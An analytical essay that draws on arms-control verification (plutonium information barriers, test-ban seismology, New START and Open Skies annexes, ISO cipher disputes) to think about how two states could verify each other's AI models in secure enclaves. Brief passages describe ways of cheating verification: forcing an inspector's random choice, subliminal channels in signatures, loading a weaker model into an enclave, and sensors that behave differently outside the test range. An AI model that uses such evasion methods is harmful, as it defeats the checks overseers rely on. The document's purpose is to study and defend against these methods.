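In joint design, both sides write the specification and each keeps a copy, so neither has to work out afterwards what the other's machine was meant to do. But one party still has to build the machine, and that party can depart from the design. A party that wants no inspections can also use its veto to keep the design unfinished. Hauck and colleagues mention an alternative in which the host builds the machine alone and gives the inspector full documentation. This might bring some of the same benefits,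 but they expect it to take more time and money than joint design because the inspector has to understand the documents afterwards. The AVNG was somewhere between the two approaches, and MacArthur and colleagues say it only partly demonstrated joint development.

They propose to combine joint design with a random choice between copies, much like the cut-and-choose method in the seismic proposals:

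1. The two sides design the machine together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement and another to take home.
4. The inspector takes the second copy apart, in private and without restrictions.
5. Both sides test the first copy together and then use it.

The host's certification of the copy used for measuring remains valid because the host was the last party to have sole access to it. The inspector never opens that copy but learns about it by examining the other one.

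A host can still gamble. Suppose it tampers with `r` of `n` copies, and the inspector always recognises a tampered copy on opening it. The host succeeds only if the inspector picks a tampered copy for the measurement and an honest one to take home. The chance of that is

`r/n × (n - r)/(n - 1)`

With ten copies, the host's best strategy is to tamper with five, which succeeds about 28% of the time but gets the host caught half the time. If the inspector takes more than one copy home, tampering with many becomes too risky. Tampering with one still succeeds one time in ten, however many of the others the inspector opens, because nobody opens the copy used for the measurement. The host has to supply more copies to lower that chance.

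These figures assume that the choice is random. Hauck and colleagues consulted an organisational psychologist and the research on stage magic, and found two ways to undermine that randomness. One is sleight of hand, in which the host swaps a copy while the inspectors are distracted, perhaps by a fire alarm, a medical emergency or a birthday cake. The other is what magicians call forcing, in which the host makes one copy the obvious pick, for example by giving it the longest power cord and leaving little time to decide. People steered this way often believe they chose freely. If forcing always works, the host needs to tamper with only one copy, and its chance of success rises from 10% to 100%.

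Inspectors can make random choices by rolling dice. They can also pick two copies together, immediately seal both in tamper-evident containers, and decide only afterwards which one to take home. An annex that relies on random choice would have to include these steps, because the guarantee depends on them as much as on the machine's design.

### One design, two prototypes

In 2007 the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which has none, began jointly developing an information barrier. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a working paper by the two countries, reports that they agreed on one design and then built a prototype in each country. Each prototype consisted of a gamma-ray detector and a box of ordinary electronic parts, with a green light and a red light. The parts were modular, so the inspector could ask the host to swap any of them and then examine the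 removed part. Even after a secret measurement, every module except the one that processed the data could be available for inspection.

Having two teams build the same design tests the written specification as well as the machine. If a sentence in the specification is ambiguous, the teams may well build different devices, which will give different results when they measure the same source. Both prototypes passed an agreed series of tests.

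The teams tested them in an exercise in Norway in June 2009. A fictional nuclear power, Torland, was dismantling a bomb called Odin while inspectors from fictional Luvania watched. To avoid spreading weapons knowledge, the countries switched roles, so Norway played the nuclear power. Cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, stood in for plutonium. The inspectors used the information barrier four times, and it confirmed the "plutonium" each time. They reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process.

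Both teams were highly confident that they had met their obligations, but there are reasons to give that confidence less weight. Nobody authenticated the host's equipment during the exercise, and the players only pretended that certification had taken place. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff, and some could have made measurements unsupervised. Relations also grew friendlier as the work went on. Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledge "obvious weaknesses" in the technology, the procedures and the host's security.

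The 2015 sequel by Norway and the United Kingdom, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, therefore separates trust from confidence. Trust is a belief about the other side's intentions, while confidence rests on evidence. States that trust each other little can still be confident that they would detect cheating, and people who get along well can mistake their trust for confidence in the process. The Norwegian and British teams were likely to make that mistake because they were friendly. M and T would be less likely to make it, but they would also get less help from each other when the text was unclear.

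In a second exercise, at a British weapons site in 2010, the hosts' written description of a storage building was ambiguous, and the inspectors misunderstood what the building was for. Security rules also kept the hosts from handing over the building's plans, which might have cleared up the confusion. A formal specification removes ambiguity inside the model, but the parties still have to agree which real building, chip or key each symbol stands for.

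By 2015 the information barrier could measure real plutonium. Its engineers had also written the software twice, once in the programming language Ada and once in assembly code, to find out which version was easier to authenticate. Assembly code is much closer to what the processor executes. Ada is easier to read, but whoever checks the Ada version must also trust the compiler that translates it.

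From this experience, Norway and the United Kingdom recommend that the parties to a treaty write a thorough design specification together. It should define which data the machine collects, how it analyses them, and all aspects of its hardware and software. They also say the parties cannot plan a machine's authentication separately from the inspection procedure, because the risks change as the procedure develops. M and T should therefore review the threat model whenever they change the protocol.

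The exercises also exposed a problem that no information barrier can solve. A machine can confirm that a container holds weapon plutonium, but not that the plutonium came from the bomb the host says it is dismantling. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialization problem. M could cheat T in the same way by loading a weaker model into the enclave and declaring it M's best. T would then test the wrong model, even though the fingerprint would match the agreed one and every proof would hold.

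### Simpler chips

Complicated electronics make authentication harder. White describes an American system from 2005 to 2008 that used commercial hardware and software wherever possible. Its designers reasoned that neither side was likely to have tampered with products sold all over the world. The system was easier to build but harder to authenticate, because commercial products do many things the measurement doesn't need, and their makers rarely publish the designs. But to combine the results, the designers replaced the general-purpose computer used in an earlier system with a single 8-bit microcontroller, a far simpler chip.

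Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, take simplicity much further. They write that after almost thirty years of research, no information barrier had won wide acceptance, and designers had struggled to show that their machines contained no hidden switches or side channels. They built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. They note that the chip uses 8-micron technology. Features that large are visible under an ordinary light microscope, so each side could compare a real chip with its published layout.

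Hackaday (2018), reporting on an earlier talk about the project, adds that engineers understand the internal structure of the 6502 extremely well and that all parties can buy the hardware themselves. The prototype used an Apple II computer with a custom circuit board made of simple parts. Also, if a chip was made decades before anyone planned the inspection, its maker had no reason to hide a switch in it to subvert that inspection.

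*Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes an earlier device, with few components, that also works without an agreed mass threshold. It compares the radiation from an item with a template recorded from a trusted reference item. But somebody has to establish that the reference item is a real warhead, which is the initialization problem again.

A 6502 could not run a modern AI model, and nobody can check a modern AI processor with a light microscope, but M and T could use a simple chip for small, critical tasks. One might sit on the enclave's output line and let through only a message of the agreed length and format. M could examine every part of that chip, although it would not stop a subliminal channel in the signature. Trusting the enclave's own processor would still mean trusting its maker.

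### Why neither system entered a treaty

The Trilateral Initiative ended for political reasons. The parties had drafted a model agreement for placing weapon material under IAEA inspection, which left the technical criteria and inspection procedures to subsidiary arrangements. According to VCDNP, the new American and Russian administrations decided by 2002 that the project had succeeded and should end. Each country was then supposed to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but neither did. Two former IAEA officials who had worked on the initiative called this a lost opportunity. They believed the technical difficulties could be overcome, though one also said that authentication remained unsolved. VNIIEF demonstrated the AVNG seven years after the initiative ended, but there was still no agreement under which it could be used.

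The British-Norwegian barrier was never part of a real treaty. The only treaty in the exercises was between two fictional states, Torland and Luvania. In 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom described the device as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection. They had first looked for technical solutions that would work wherever a state dismantled warheads, but came to think that the right solution depends on a treaty's purpose and how much information it allows inspectors to have. Luke drew a similar conclusion from the AVNG, and says it is a waste of resources to research information barriers without a specific agreement in mind.

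## Technical annexes in the test-ban, New START and Open Skies treaties

The plutonium engineers had a machine but no treaty under which to use it. In three other cases, Washington and Moscow did put technical procedures into binding agreements. The test-ban treaty limits the size of nuclear tests, New START limited long-range nuclear weapons, and Open Skies allows observation flights. In each case, the parties had to deal with measurements that one side doubted or equipment that went out of date. M and T should expect similar problems, since after their agreement is in force someone may find a flaw in their protocol or break the chip it relies on.

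### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the limit had little to do with what anyone could measure. The director of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower.

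Both countries planned to check compliance mainly with seismometers. An analyst averages the magnitude of the ground waves recorded at many stations, then converts it to a yield with a formula:

`M = A + B log q + bias correction`

`M` is the magnitude, `q` is the yield in kilotons, and `A` and `B` are constants worked out from past tests. The bias correction allows for differences in the rock. Hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, so an explosion in Kazakhstan produces stronger signals than an equal one in Nevada. The Americans had derived their formula from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where the rock is similar. In 1965 they exploded an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT in Alaska, and the formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

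The treaty's original protocol required each side to hand over technical data, including the yields of two tests for each geologically distinct area. These data would have helped to settle the correction, but the exchange was due only once both sides had ratified the treaty. The United States did not seek ratification for years, and the exchange did not take place until June 1988. The American values of `A` and `B` were also classified, so Soviet scientists could not repeat the American calculation, and the two governments had no agreed way to calculate whether a test had exceeded the limit.

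The US Air Force ran the American monitoring network. In 1977 its scientific panel unanimously accepted that a correction was necessary, but recommended one about half as large as the data suggested, so as not to underestimate Soviet tests. Because the scale is logarithmic, half the necessary correction leaves an estimate too high by the square root of the original factor. The estimate for LONGSHOT, an 80-kiloton explosion, was 300 kilotons, or 3.75 times too high. Half the correction would have lowered it to about 155 kilotons, which would still have looked like a violation. From 1981 to 1990, American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

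Officials also misused the uncertainty in the measurements. American experts considered their seismic estimates accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or lower, and an equal chance of being measured above 600. A government planning to cheat could not control whether the estimate would be too low or too high.

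The factor of two was also out of date. It assumed that analysts used a single type of seismic wave, but they could combine independent types. If each of `Z` methods is accurate to within a factor `K`, the combination is accurate to within

`F = K^(1/√Z)`

With `K = 2`, combining two methods gives a factor of 1.6, and combining three gives 1.5. Policymakers continued to hear "a factor of two" because the government had not formally adopted the combined method.

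### A cable beside the bomb

President Reagan wanted to renegotiate the treaty around an American technique called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and recorders on the surface track how fast the cable shortens over a few thousandths of a second. Analysts then calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

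The Reagan administration called this a direct measurement, but it estimates the yield from the movement of the ground, as a seismometer does. The estimate also depends on how the host sets up the test. At a depth of 700 metres, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes it by about 50 kilotons. The result also varies with the part of the recording used. For an American test with an announced yield of 62 kilotons, one stretch gave estimates from 45 to 175 kilotons, with an average of 110, while a narrower stretch gave an average of 60. The analysts knew which stretch to use from experience with similar tests in similar rock, which neither side had for the other's test site.

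In 1988 the two countries tried out their methods in the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. At the Nevada test, the two CORRTEX recorders gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, but the State Department said the test complied with the treaty. According to the Soviet news agency TASS, the distant seismometers that American specialists had dismissed as unreliable gave 140 kilotons, the planned yield. CORRTEX was supposed to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a 140-kiloton test could easily produce such readings, and the United States had probably not broken the treaty. But American officials had treated similar readings from Soviet tests as evidence of cheating.

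A new verification protocol followed in June 1990. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, it gave the other side the right to measure the explosion with a cable in a nearby hole and to use seismic stations inside the testing country. Because small changes in layout could ruin the measurement, the negotiators had to regulate the canister and the hole as well as the instruments.

The host also had a worry, because a cable that close to a weapon can pick up the electrical pulse from the explosion, which may reveal how the weapon works. The protocol therefore allowed for an "anti-intrusiveness device" on the equipment to keep the recorders from capturing anything beyond the required signal. It served much the same purpose as the information barrier in the plutonium project, but the two governments wrote this device into a treaty.

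The US Senate approved the treaty and its protocol unanimously in September 1990, sixteen years after the signing. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the delay was mostly political. CORRTEX works only if inspectors can prepare a hole beside the bomb in advance, so it cannot detect a secret test and would be useless for policing a complete ban. A senior Pentagon official wrote, soon after leaving the administration in 1988, that some colleagues saw this as an advantage, because spending longer on a method irrelevant to a complete ban would make it easier to put the ban off.

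Both writers had a stake in this argument. Van der Vink worked for a seismology consortium, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that opposed nuclear testing. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had also concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology. Administration witnesses called that study flawed but supplied no technical evidence when a House committee asked for it.

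M and T's agreement would be open to the same tactic. A government that no longer wanted the tests could announce that the protocol verifier had not covered some attack, and ask for more study. If the specification were public, outside experts could at least check whether the attack worked. In the test-ban dispute, outsiders could not repeat the American calculation because they lacked the constants. The US government even refused to release Soviet yield data that Moscow had allowed it to publish.

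Export rules can also block an agreed measurement. In 1979 American negotiators offered to install a seismic station in Obninsk, Russia, and the Soviets accepted a few months later. By then the Soviet Union had intervened in Afghanistan, and the United States decided that new controls on technology transfer prevented it from supplying the equipment. M and T could face the same problem if the processor named in their annex came under export controls.

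### New START's three tiers

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, according to Wikipedia's *New START*. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes three tiers: a sixteen-article treaty, a ten-part protocol and three annexes. The treaty contains the limits and the basic duties. The protocol defines terms and sets the rules for notifications and inspections. The annexes contain the working detail, including the minimum size of a photograph.

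All three tiers were legally binding, but the procedures for changing them differed. An amendment to the treaty itself needed the same approval as the original, which in the United States means a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Bilateral Consultative Commission, a body of representatives from both sides, could agree on changes to the protocol and annexes without going back to either legislature, as long as the changes did not affect substantive rights or obligations under the treaty.

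The *Annex on Inspection Activities* includes the kind of rule that the test ban lacked. Inspectors measure each dimension of a missile at least twice and average the results. They accept an average within 3% of the owner's declared figure, so a missile declared as 20 metres long can measure between 19.4 and 20.6 metres. The annex also specifies where to measure from and to. For some types of missile, the length runs from the edge of the first-stage engine nozzle to the point where the missile joins its front section. Two teams that follow these instructions should reach the same verdict, and either can repeat the calculation.

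### Checking that an object is not a warhead

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024) describes two kinds of inspection. Each side could make up to ten Type One inspections a year, at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could pick one missile and count its warheads. It could also make eight Type Two inspections, at sites that held only non-deployed systems. Inspectors could use a radiation detector to check the host's claim that an object was non-nuclear.

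The detectors count neutrons, which plutonium gives off without any outside stimulus. A check compares the number of neutrons beside the object with the number in the surroundings. Combined with rules from START I, the 1991 treaty that preceded New START, the annex's equipment list shows how such a check works:

1. The host examines the detectors when they arrive in the country. Under a decision by START I's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the host had five days for this and could partly take the detectors apart, as long as the inspectors were present and the methods did no damage.
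2. The inspectors confirm that the detectors still work. They carry a small radioactive source that emits about 3,000 neutrons a second, with a stand and measuring tapes to place it at a known distance.
3. The inspectors count the background neutrons at the site for a fixed time.
4. They count again, for the same time, beside the object.
5. If the second count is not significantly higher than the first, the detector has found no sign that the declaration is false.

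The annex's requirements for Russian detectors allow a rough calculation of how well this works. A detector must register at least 20 counts per second when one neutron per second crosses each square centimetre. At one metre, the neutrons from the test source have spread over a sphere of about 126,000 square centimetres, so the detector registers

`20 × 3,000 / 126,000 ≈ 0.48 counts per second`

or about 70 counts in 150 seconds, the longest counting time in the annex. Four kilograms of weapon plutonium emit roughly 240,000 neutrons a second, 80 times as many as the source, and would produce about 5,700 counts.

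Suppose the background is 50 counts. Counts of random events typically vary by about the square root of their average, here about 7. If the parties agreed to accept counts up to four times that variation above background, an object would pass with up to 78 counts. A non-nuclear object would fail about once in tens of thousands of checks, while unshielded weapon plutonium would fail every time.

The host can accept this check without an information barrier. A neutron count reveals much less about a weapon's design than the gamma-ray data in the plutonium project, and if the host has told the truth, the object has no nuclear secrets to reveal. M and T could likewise test the negative claim wherever possible. For example, checking that a data centre is not running a forbidden program might reveal less than checking what it is running.

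Detecting no extra neutrons does not prove that an object is non-nuclear. Highly enriched uranium, the other main bomb material, emits very few neutrons, and shielding can absorb the neutrons from plutonium. The check is sound only if the parties can assume that the weapons in question contain plutonium and that nobody has shielded the object. A formal specification would have to state both assumptions in its threat model, where the other side could challenge them.

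The annex describes the Russian detector's software in three short clauses. The software must have two modes. One counts all the neutrons in a period that the operator sets. The other, called SEARCH, shows how far the count exceeds the background, "with account taken of the statistical significance of obtained values". That phrase does not specify how large an excess must be to be significant, so two programmers could follow it and write programs that disagree about the same object. The requirements also include no source code, version number or fingerprint for the software. Inspectors with a simple counter and a test source could probably manage without these, but T needs them because the software in M's enclave handles T's secrets and produces the result.

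### How equipment changes under the annex

The two countries described their detectors differently. The American list names the products, including neutron detectors custom-built by Sandia and a modified version of a commercial counter, the Eberline ESP-2. The Russian list mostly sets performance requirements, such as 16 hours of battery life and a maximum weight of five kilograms. A named product gives the host something definite to check the delivered machine against, but its manufacturer may stop making it. Performance requirements let the inspector buy a newer model, but the host then knows less about what is inside it. The Russian list also names one particular USB adapter, which could raise a question about the annex if that adapter were discontinued.

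The annex therefore includes rules for changing it. The more a change could matter to the other side, the more agreement it needs.

| Change | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Replace equipment with an identical item | Host's agreement, and a list sent with the notice of the inspection |
| Replace equipment with a different item of matching purpose and characteristics | Agreement through diplomatic channels before delivery |
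| Replace equipment with an item of different purpose or characteristics | Agreement in the commission |
| Use a new type of inspection aircraft | Notice, effective after three months; the commission handles objections |
| Extend the boundary of an inspection site | Notice, with a new diagram within 72 hours |
| Remove buildings from a site because they are no longer used for treaty items | Agreement in the commission, including on how to inspect them |

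The last two rows give different rules for redrawing a boundary. A state does not need consent to enlarge the area open to inspectors, but it generally does need consent to exclude standing buildings from that area. If it has demolished the buildings, it only has to give notice, since nothing is left to inspect.

The host may also impound a piece of equipment at once, without first having to prove anything, if it believes the equipment can do something unrelated to the inspection. The commission discusses the matter afterwards. This protects the host's secrets while the two sides argue, but it also lets a host obstruct an inspection by claiming to be suspicious.

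START I shows that such a commission can keep technical text up to date. Its Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission replaced individual subparagraphs of the inspection annex, including the list of detector parts. A cable in the U.S. Mission in Geneva's *JCIC-XXVII* (2005) reproduces one of these decisions, Agreement Number 54 on replacing radiation detectors, which the parties signed on 7 June 2005. The treaty was then almost fourteen years old, so the commission had averaged about four agreements a year. By then the parties were the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, so the method had also remained in use after the break-up of the Soviet Union, one of the two original signatories.

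New START could not survive a political break. It entered into force on 5 February 2011, and the United States and Russia extended it in 2021 for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, though it promised to keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its annexes are no longer binding and are now useful mainly as a model for later drafters.

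### Cameras under the Open Skies treaty

The Treaty on Open Skies, which took effect in 2002, lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. It has more than thirty members, including most of Europe. The treaty limits the resolution of ordinary cameras to 30 centimetres so that members can see tanks and airfields but not finer detail. At that resolution, objects less than 30 centimetres apart should blur into one.

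Resolution depends on height as well as on the camera, so the members turn the limit into a minimum flying height for each camera. They photograph striped targets on the ground from a known height `H` and find the smallest separation `L`, in centimetres, that the camera can distinguish. For a simple camera, the blur grows in proportion to the height, so the lowest permitted height is

`Hmin = H × 30 / L`

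The treaty limits image resolution to 30 centimetres, so an aircraft using a camera that resolves 25 centimetres from 1,500 metres must stay above 1,800 metres. The full method also corrects for the contrast of the target. The minimum height works like a variable threshold in a formal specification, because each new camera gets its own height without any change to the 30-centimetre limit or the treaty.

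Before a member uses an aircraft, the others can take part in its certification. Their specialists examine the aircraft and its sensors on the ground, then watch it photograph the test targets from the air. Every member that might have to admit the aircraft can therefore see the evidence for its minimum height.

Digital cameras made the evidence harder to interpret. With film, the sharpness of a picture depends mostly on the lens, the film and the height. In a digital camera, software turns the sensor's output into a picture. That software could blur the pictures to a resolution of 30 centimetres for the examiners and keep a sharper copy, or behave differently once the aircraft has left the test range. Test photographs cannot rule out either possibility. The examiners would need to study the software, and later confirm that the aircraft was still running the version they had studied. A software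 fingerprint would help them confirm this if they trusted the device that computed it.

In September 2018, specialists from many member states examined a Russian Tu-214ON aircraft with digital sensors. The American delegation refused to sign the certification, then approved it later that month. Senior American military officers had warned since 2016 that digital sensors would improve Russia's intelligence gathering. But the members had already agreed to allow digital sensors, and the certification was only meant to check whether this aircraft met the agreed limits. A state that regrets a technical decision can reopen it whenever new equipment needs its signature. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021, both over wider disputes.

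### Whether a security repair is a technical change

Errors took very different lengths of time to correct under the three treaties. The Americans knew by the mid-1960s that a seismic correction was needed, yet accusations based on too small a correction continued until 1990. The correction was part of a secret American formula, so no joint body could fix it. Under New START, an inspector could replace a broken detector with an identical one for the next inspection, but a new kind of detector had to wait for the commission, which had no deadline. Under Open Skies, the objection to the Russian aircraft lasted only weeks, but that was because Washington changed its mind.

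If M and T copied New START's rule, their commission could repair the protocol only if the repair did not change substantive rights or obligations. Replacing `n` with `hash(n)`, which stops M from attaching T's random number to other questions, should qualify, because it gives T an assurance the agreement had already promised and deprives M only of a way to cheat.

Other repairs are harder to classify. Requiring a separate submission from T for each run would stop M from picking the best of ten scores, but it would also prevent M from restarting a test after a power failure without asking T. M could reasonably call that a loss of control over its own machine. If researchers found a way to extract signing keys from the agreed chip, the states would have to choose another, perhaps from a manufacturer in a different country, which would change whom each state has to trust. Either state could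 call this a new bargain even if every message in the protocol stayed the same.

A formal specification draws a clearer line between technical and substantive changes than the words "substantive rights" do. The annex could define a change as technical if it alters only the protocol model and both sides have checked a proof that the new version satisfies the existing property list under the existing threat model. Any change to the property list or the threat model would need fuller consent. By this test, `hash(n)` is a technical change. The one-run rule is substantive because it adds a property, and a new chip is substantive if it comes with new assumptions about its maker. New START's rules for site diagrams are similar, since a state needs consent mainly when it wants to take something away from the inspectors.

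The rule would fail if the property list omitted something a state cares about. The experts who approved the silo protocol would have passed a new version that widened the subliminal channel, because no property on their list covered hidden messages. M and T could guard against this by letting either side object within a fixed period, as New START did with inspection aircraft. They would also have to decide whether testing continues during an objection. If it continues with the flawed protocol, M can keep exploiting the flaw, but if it stops, M can avoid tests by objecting to every repair. The drafters could reduce that incentive by agreeing in advance on a backup protocol, with a different chip and signature scheme, and switching to it automatically while the commission considers the repair.

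## Cryptographic standards negotiated among rival states at ISO

M and T would probably take the ciphers and signature schemes in their annex from published standards rather than invent their own. American, Chinese and Russian delegates already vote on some of these standards in JTC 1/SC 27, an information-security subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Business Plan* (2022) lists 49 participating and 32 observing members in 2021. One of the subcommittee's working groups still lists American and Chinese co-editors for the same project (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, 2026).

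### How a draft becomes a standard

A proposal usually begins with a study period, in which the working group asks whether anyone needs the new standard and whether it is secure. An editor then writes a working draft and revises it as experts comment. After that, countries vote on a committee draft, a draft international standard and a final draft. Amendments to existing standards go through similar stages. Dunkelman, a computer scientist who has represented Israel at ISO, explains in *Adventures in Cryptographic Standardization* that a country can send as many experts as it likes to the half-yearly meetings but has one vote in a formal ballot.

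The committee stage requires consensus, which ISO and IEC define as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. If consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds majority may be enough. At the next stage, ISO (2020) requires approval from at least 75% of the members that vote.

*An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* reports that many countries approve by default, so a "yes" vote does not always mean that someone has studied the mathematics. Ashur and Luykx, who wrote it, both took part in the working group as experts. M and T would have only two votes between them, so neither could count on an inattentive majority.

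### Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices such as radio tags. A year later the American delegation proposed them for an ISO standard. Only four countries answered the first call for comments. Russia and the United States were in favour, and Norway and Germany, both American allies, were against.

The allies' distrust came largely from Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA designed and ISO adopted in 2005. In 2007 researchers showed that it could contain a backdoor, and ISO later withdrew it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's efforts to weaken commercial encryption. *NSA backs down in encryption row*, a 2017 Reuters report on iTnews, quotes Dunkelman on Simon and Speck: "I don't trust the designers." A British delegate, Chris Mitchell, supported the ciphers because nobody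 had broken them, but he agreed that trust in American government participants was "non-existent".

Two of the designers were also the project's editors, so they drafted the questions and answered the objections. The first call for comments had contained a question about whether the standard should include the ciphers at all. The second omitted that question. When experts later raised doubts about security, the editors replied that the group had already decided to start the amendment.

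Delegates asked above all for a design rationale, in which designers explain which attacks they tried and why they chose each number in the cipher. The NSA refused at first. Its designers offered ISO one in April 2017, and in June Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues made it public as *Notes on the design and analysis of SIMON and SPECK*. The argument that followed was mostly about rounds, the simple steps a block cipher repeats many times to scramble data. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds, and the security margin is the share of the full cipher's rounds beyond the reach of the best attack. The designers claimed margins of about 30% on average and over 25% in every case.

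Delegates tried to reproduce those margins. Take the version of Simon with 128-bit blocks and a 128-bit key, which has 68 rounds. By the designers' own account, the best single statistical pattern becomes too weak to use after 37 rounds. Many patterns acting together might extend this by "50% or so", and an attacker can add a round at each end:

`37 × 1.5 + 2 = 57.5 rounds, a margin of 15%`

When delegates pointed out the discrepancy, the designers replaced 50% with 25% and said that the first figure had been a very conservative upper bound:

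`37 × 1.25 + 2 = 48.25 rounds, a margin of 29%`

The second result fits the claim, but the designers did not show how they arrived at either percentage. This left the delegates in much the same position as the Soviet scientists who could not repeat the American yield calculation because its constants were secret.

The countries voted three times at the committee stage. During the process, the editors dropped the ciphers' smaller versions, which critics considered the weakest.

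| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, closed in February 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Second, later in 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Third, closed in February 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The first ballot fell one vote short of two-thirds, and 26 countries abstained. The second passed by one vote, but the opposition continued and the group ordered a third. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight of the sixteen countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The group explained that the designers had refused requests for more information, and that its decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' security.

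NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper*, published in August 2018, quotes that last point. It also cites more than 70 outside analyses and reports that the agency has certified the versions with the longest keys to protect American national security systems. The paper is correct that most of the countries voting for or against the ciphers supported them in all three ballots. It gives the effective threshold as 75%, which matches ISO's rule for the next stage, and none of the ballots would have met it.

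The NSA also attests that it knows of no technique that would let anyone exploit the ciphers. In late 2017 the editors had refused to tell delegates whether the agency knew of attacks beyond the published ones. An answer then might have persuaded one or two delegates, though nobody outside the agency could have checked it. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO* (2018), doubts that the ciphers contain backdoors. The delegates who voted against the ciphers did not need to show that backdoors existed, because under a consensus rule the proposer must persuade the others.

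The ciphers still became ISO standards through a different subcommittee, SC 31. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that in November 2018 ISO published separate standards for their use in radio tags. M and T should therefore agree on which body's approval counts, or a state that loses in one committee may try another.

### Streebog and Kuznyechik

Russia's proposals led to a similar dispute. The hash function Streebog became a Russian standard in 2012, and the block cipher Kuznyechik followed in 2015. Both use the same substitution table, or S-box, which replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. The security of both designs depends heavily on this table because the rest of each design is linear, so an attacker could undo it with simple algebra.

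In *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box*, Shishkin and Marshalko (2018), the Russian editors of the proposal, told the working group that the designers had found the S-box by a pseudorandom search in 2007. The memo lists five properties that the search aimed for, such as resistance to the main statistical attacks, and says that "no secret structure was enforced".

Léo Perrin, a French cryptographer, had already found two hidden structures in the table with colleagues. He published a third and much simpler one in *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (2019). Set aside 16 of the 256 inputs. The other 240 fall into 16 groups of 15, and the table sends each group into its own block of 16 outputs, following the same pattern every time. There are about 2^1684 ways to arrange 256 bytes in a table, and only about 2^82.6 of them have this structure. Perrin (2020), in *On the S-Box of Streebog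 and Kuznyechik*, puts the chance of getting one at random at

`2^82.6 / 2^1684 ≈ 2^-1601`

which is like winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

Random search is not a believable explanation for the table's structure, despite two arguments from the designers. They replied that a search for good properties might favour such tables. But if one random table in `N` passes the tests, testing can multiply the chance of getting such a table by at most `N`, and the designers would have had to try about `N` tables to find one that passes. Even if they had tried 2^80, far more than they could have managed in 2007, the chance would be no better than 2^-1521. They also argued that every table has some structure if one looks hard enough. For that to explain the result, there would have to be around 2^1500 other families of tables as rare and as simple as this one.

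The structure is not necessarily a backdoor, and Perrin has found no attack that uses it. One known type of backdoor needs a table that maps simple blocks of inputs to simple blocks of outputs, but only the Russian table's outputs have this form. Perrin considers the designers' motives less important than whether the structure could lead to an attack. He advises against using the algorithms until the designers explain the whole design.

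*Meeting Report for the Discussion on Kuznyechik and Streebog* (Yoshida and Hammell, 2019) records the delegates' argument about this in Tel Aviv. Denmark, Austria, Britain, France, Germany and the United States wanted an explanation or more time. Vasily Shishkin replied for Russia that nobody had shown an attack, and that ISO still listed SHA-1, an older hash function that researchers had broken. He also said that Russia used the algorithms to protect classified information and would be "dumb" to put a weakness in them. The cryptographer Tanja Lange pointed out that the United States had recommended Dual EC for government use too. When a French delegate asked whether Russia could replace the table, Shishkin said this would be very difficult, because Russia and other former Soviet countries had already made the algorithms national standards.

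The group agreed on a six-month study, led by Shishkin and an Austrian critic, Stephan Krenn. They would ask for any known attacks and for the probability of finding such a structure by chance. Experts from Russia and other countries worked on the questions together. This was an improvement on the Simon and Speck project, where the designers had drafted the questions. But at a meeting in Paris that October, the alleged designer of the table told Perrin that he had lost the program that generated it. According to Dunkelman, the group cancelled the Kuznyechik project at that meeting.

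China had a cipher, SM4, in the same project. Dunkelman writes that the Chinese delegates had supplied all their design documents without being asked. They accepted a six-month delay but wanted a way to separate the two ciphers. ISO/IEC (2021) eventually published SM4 on its own.

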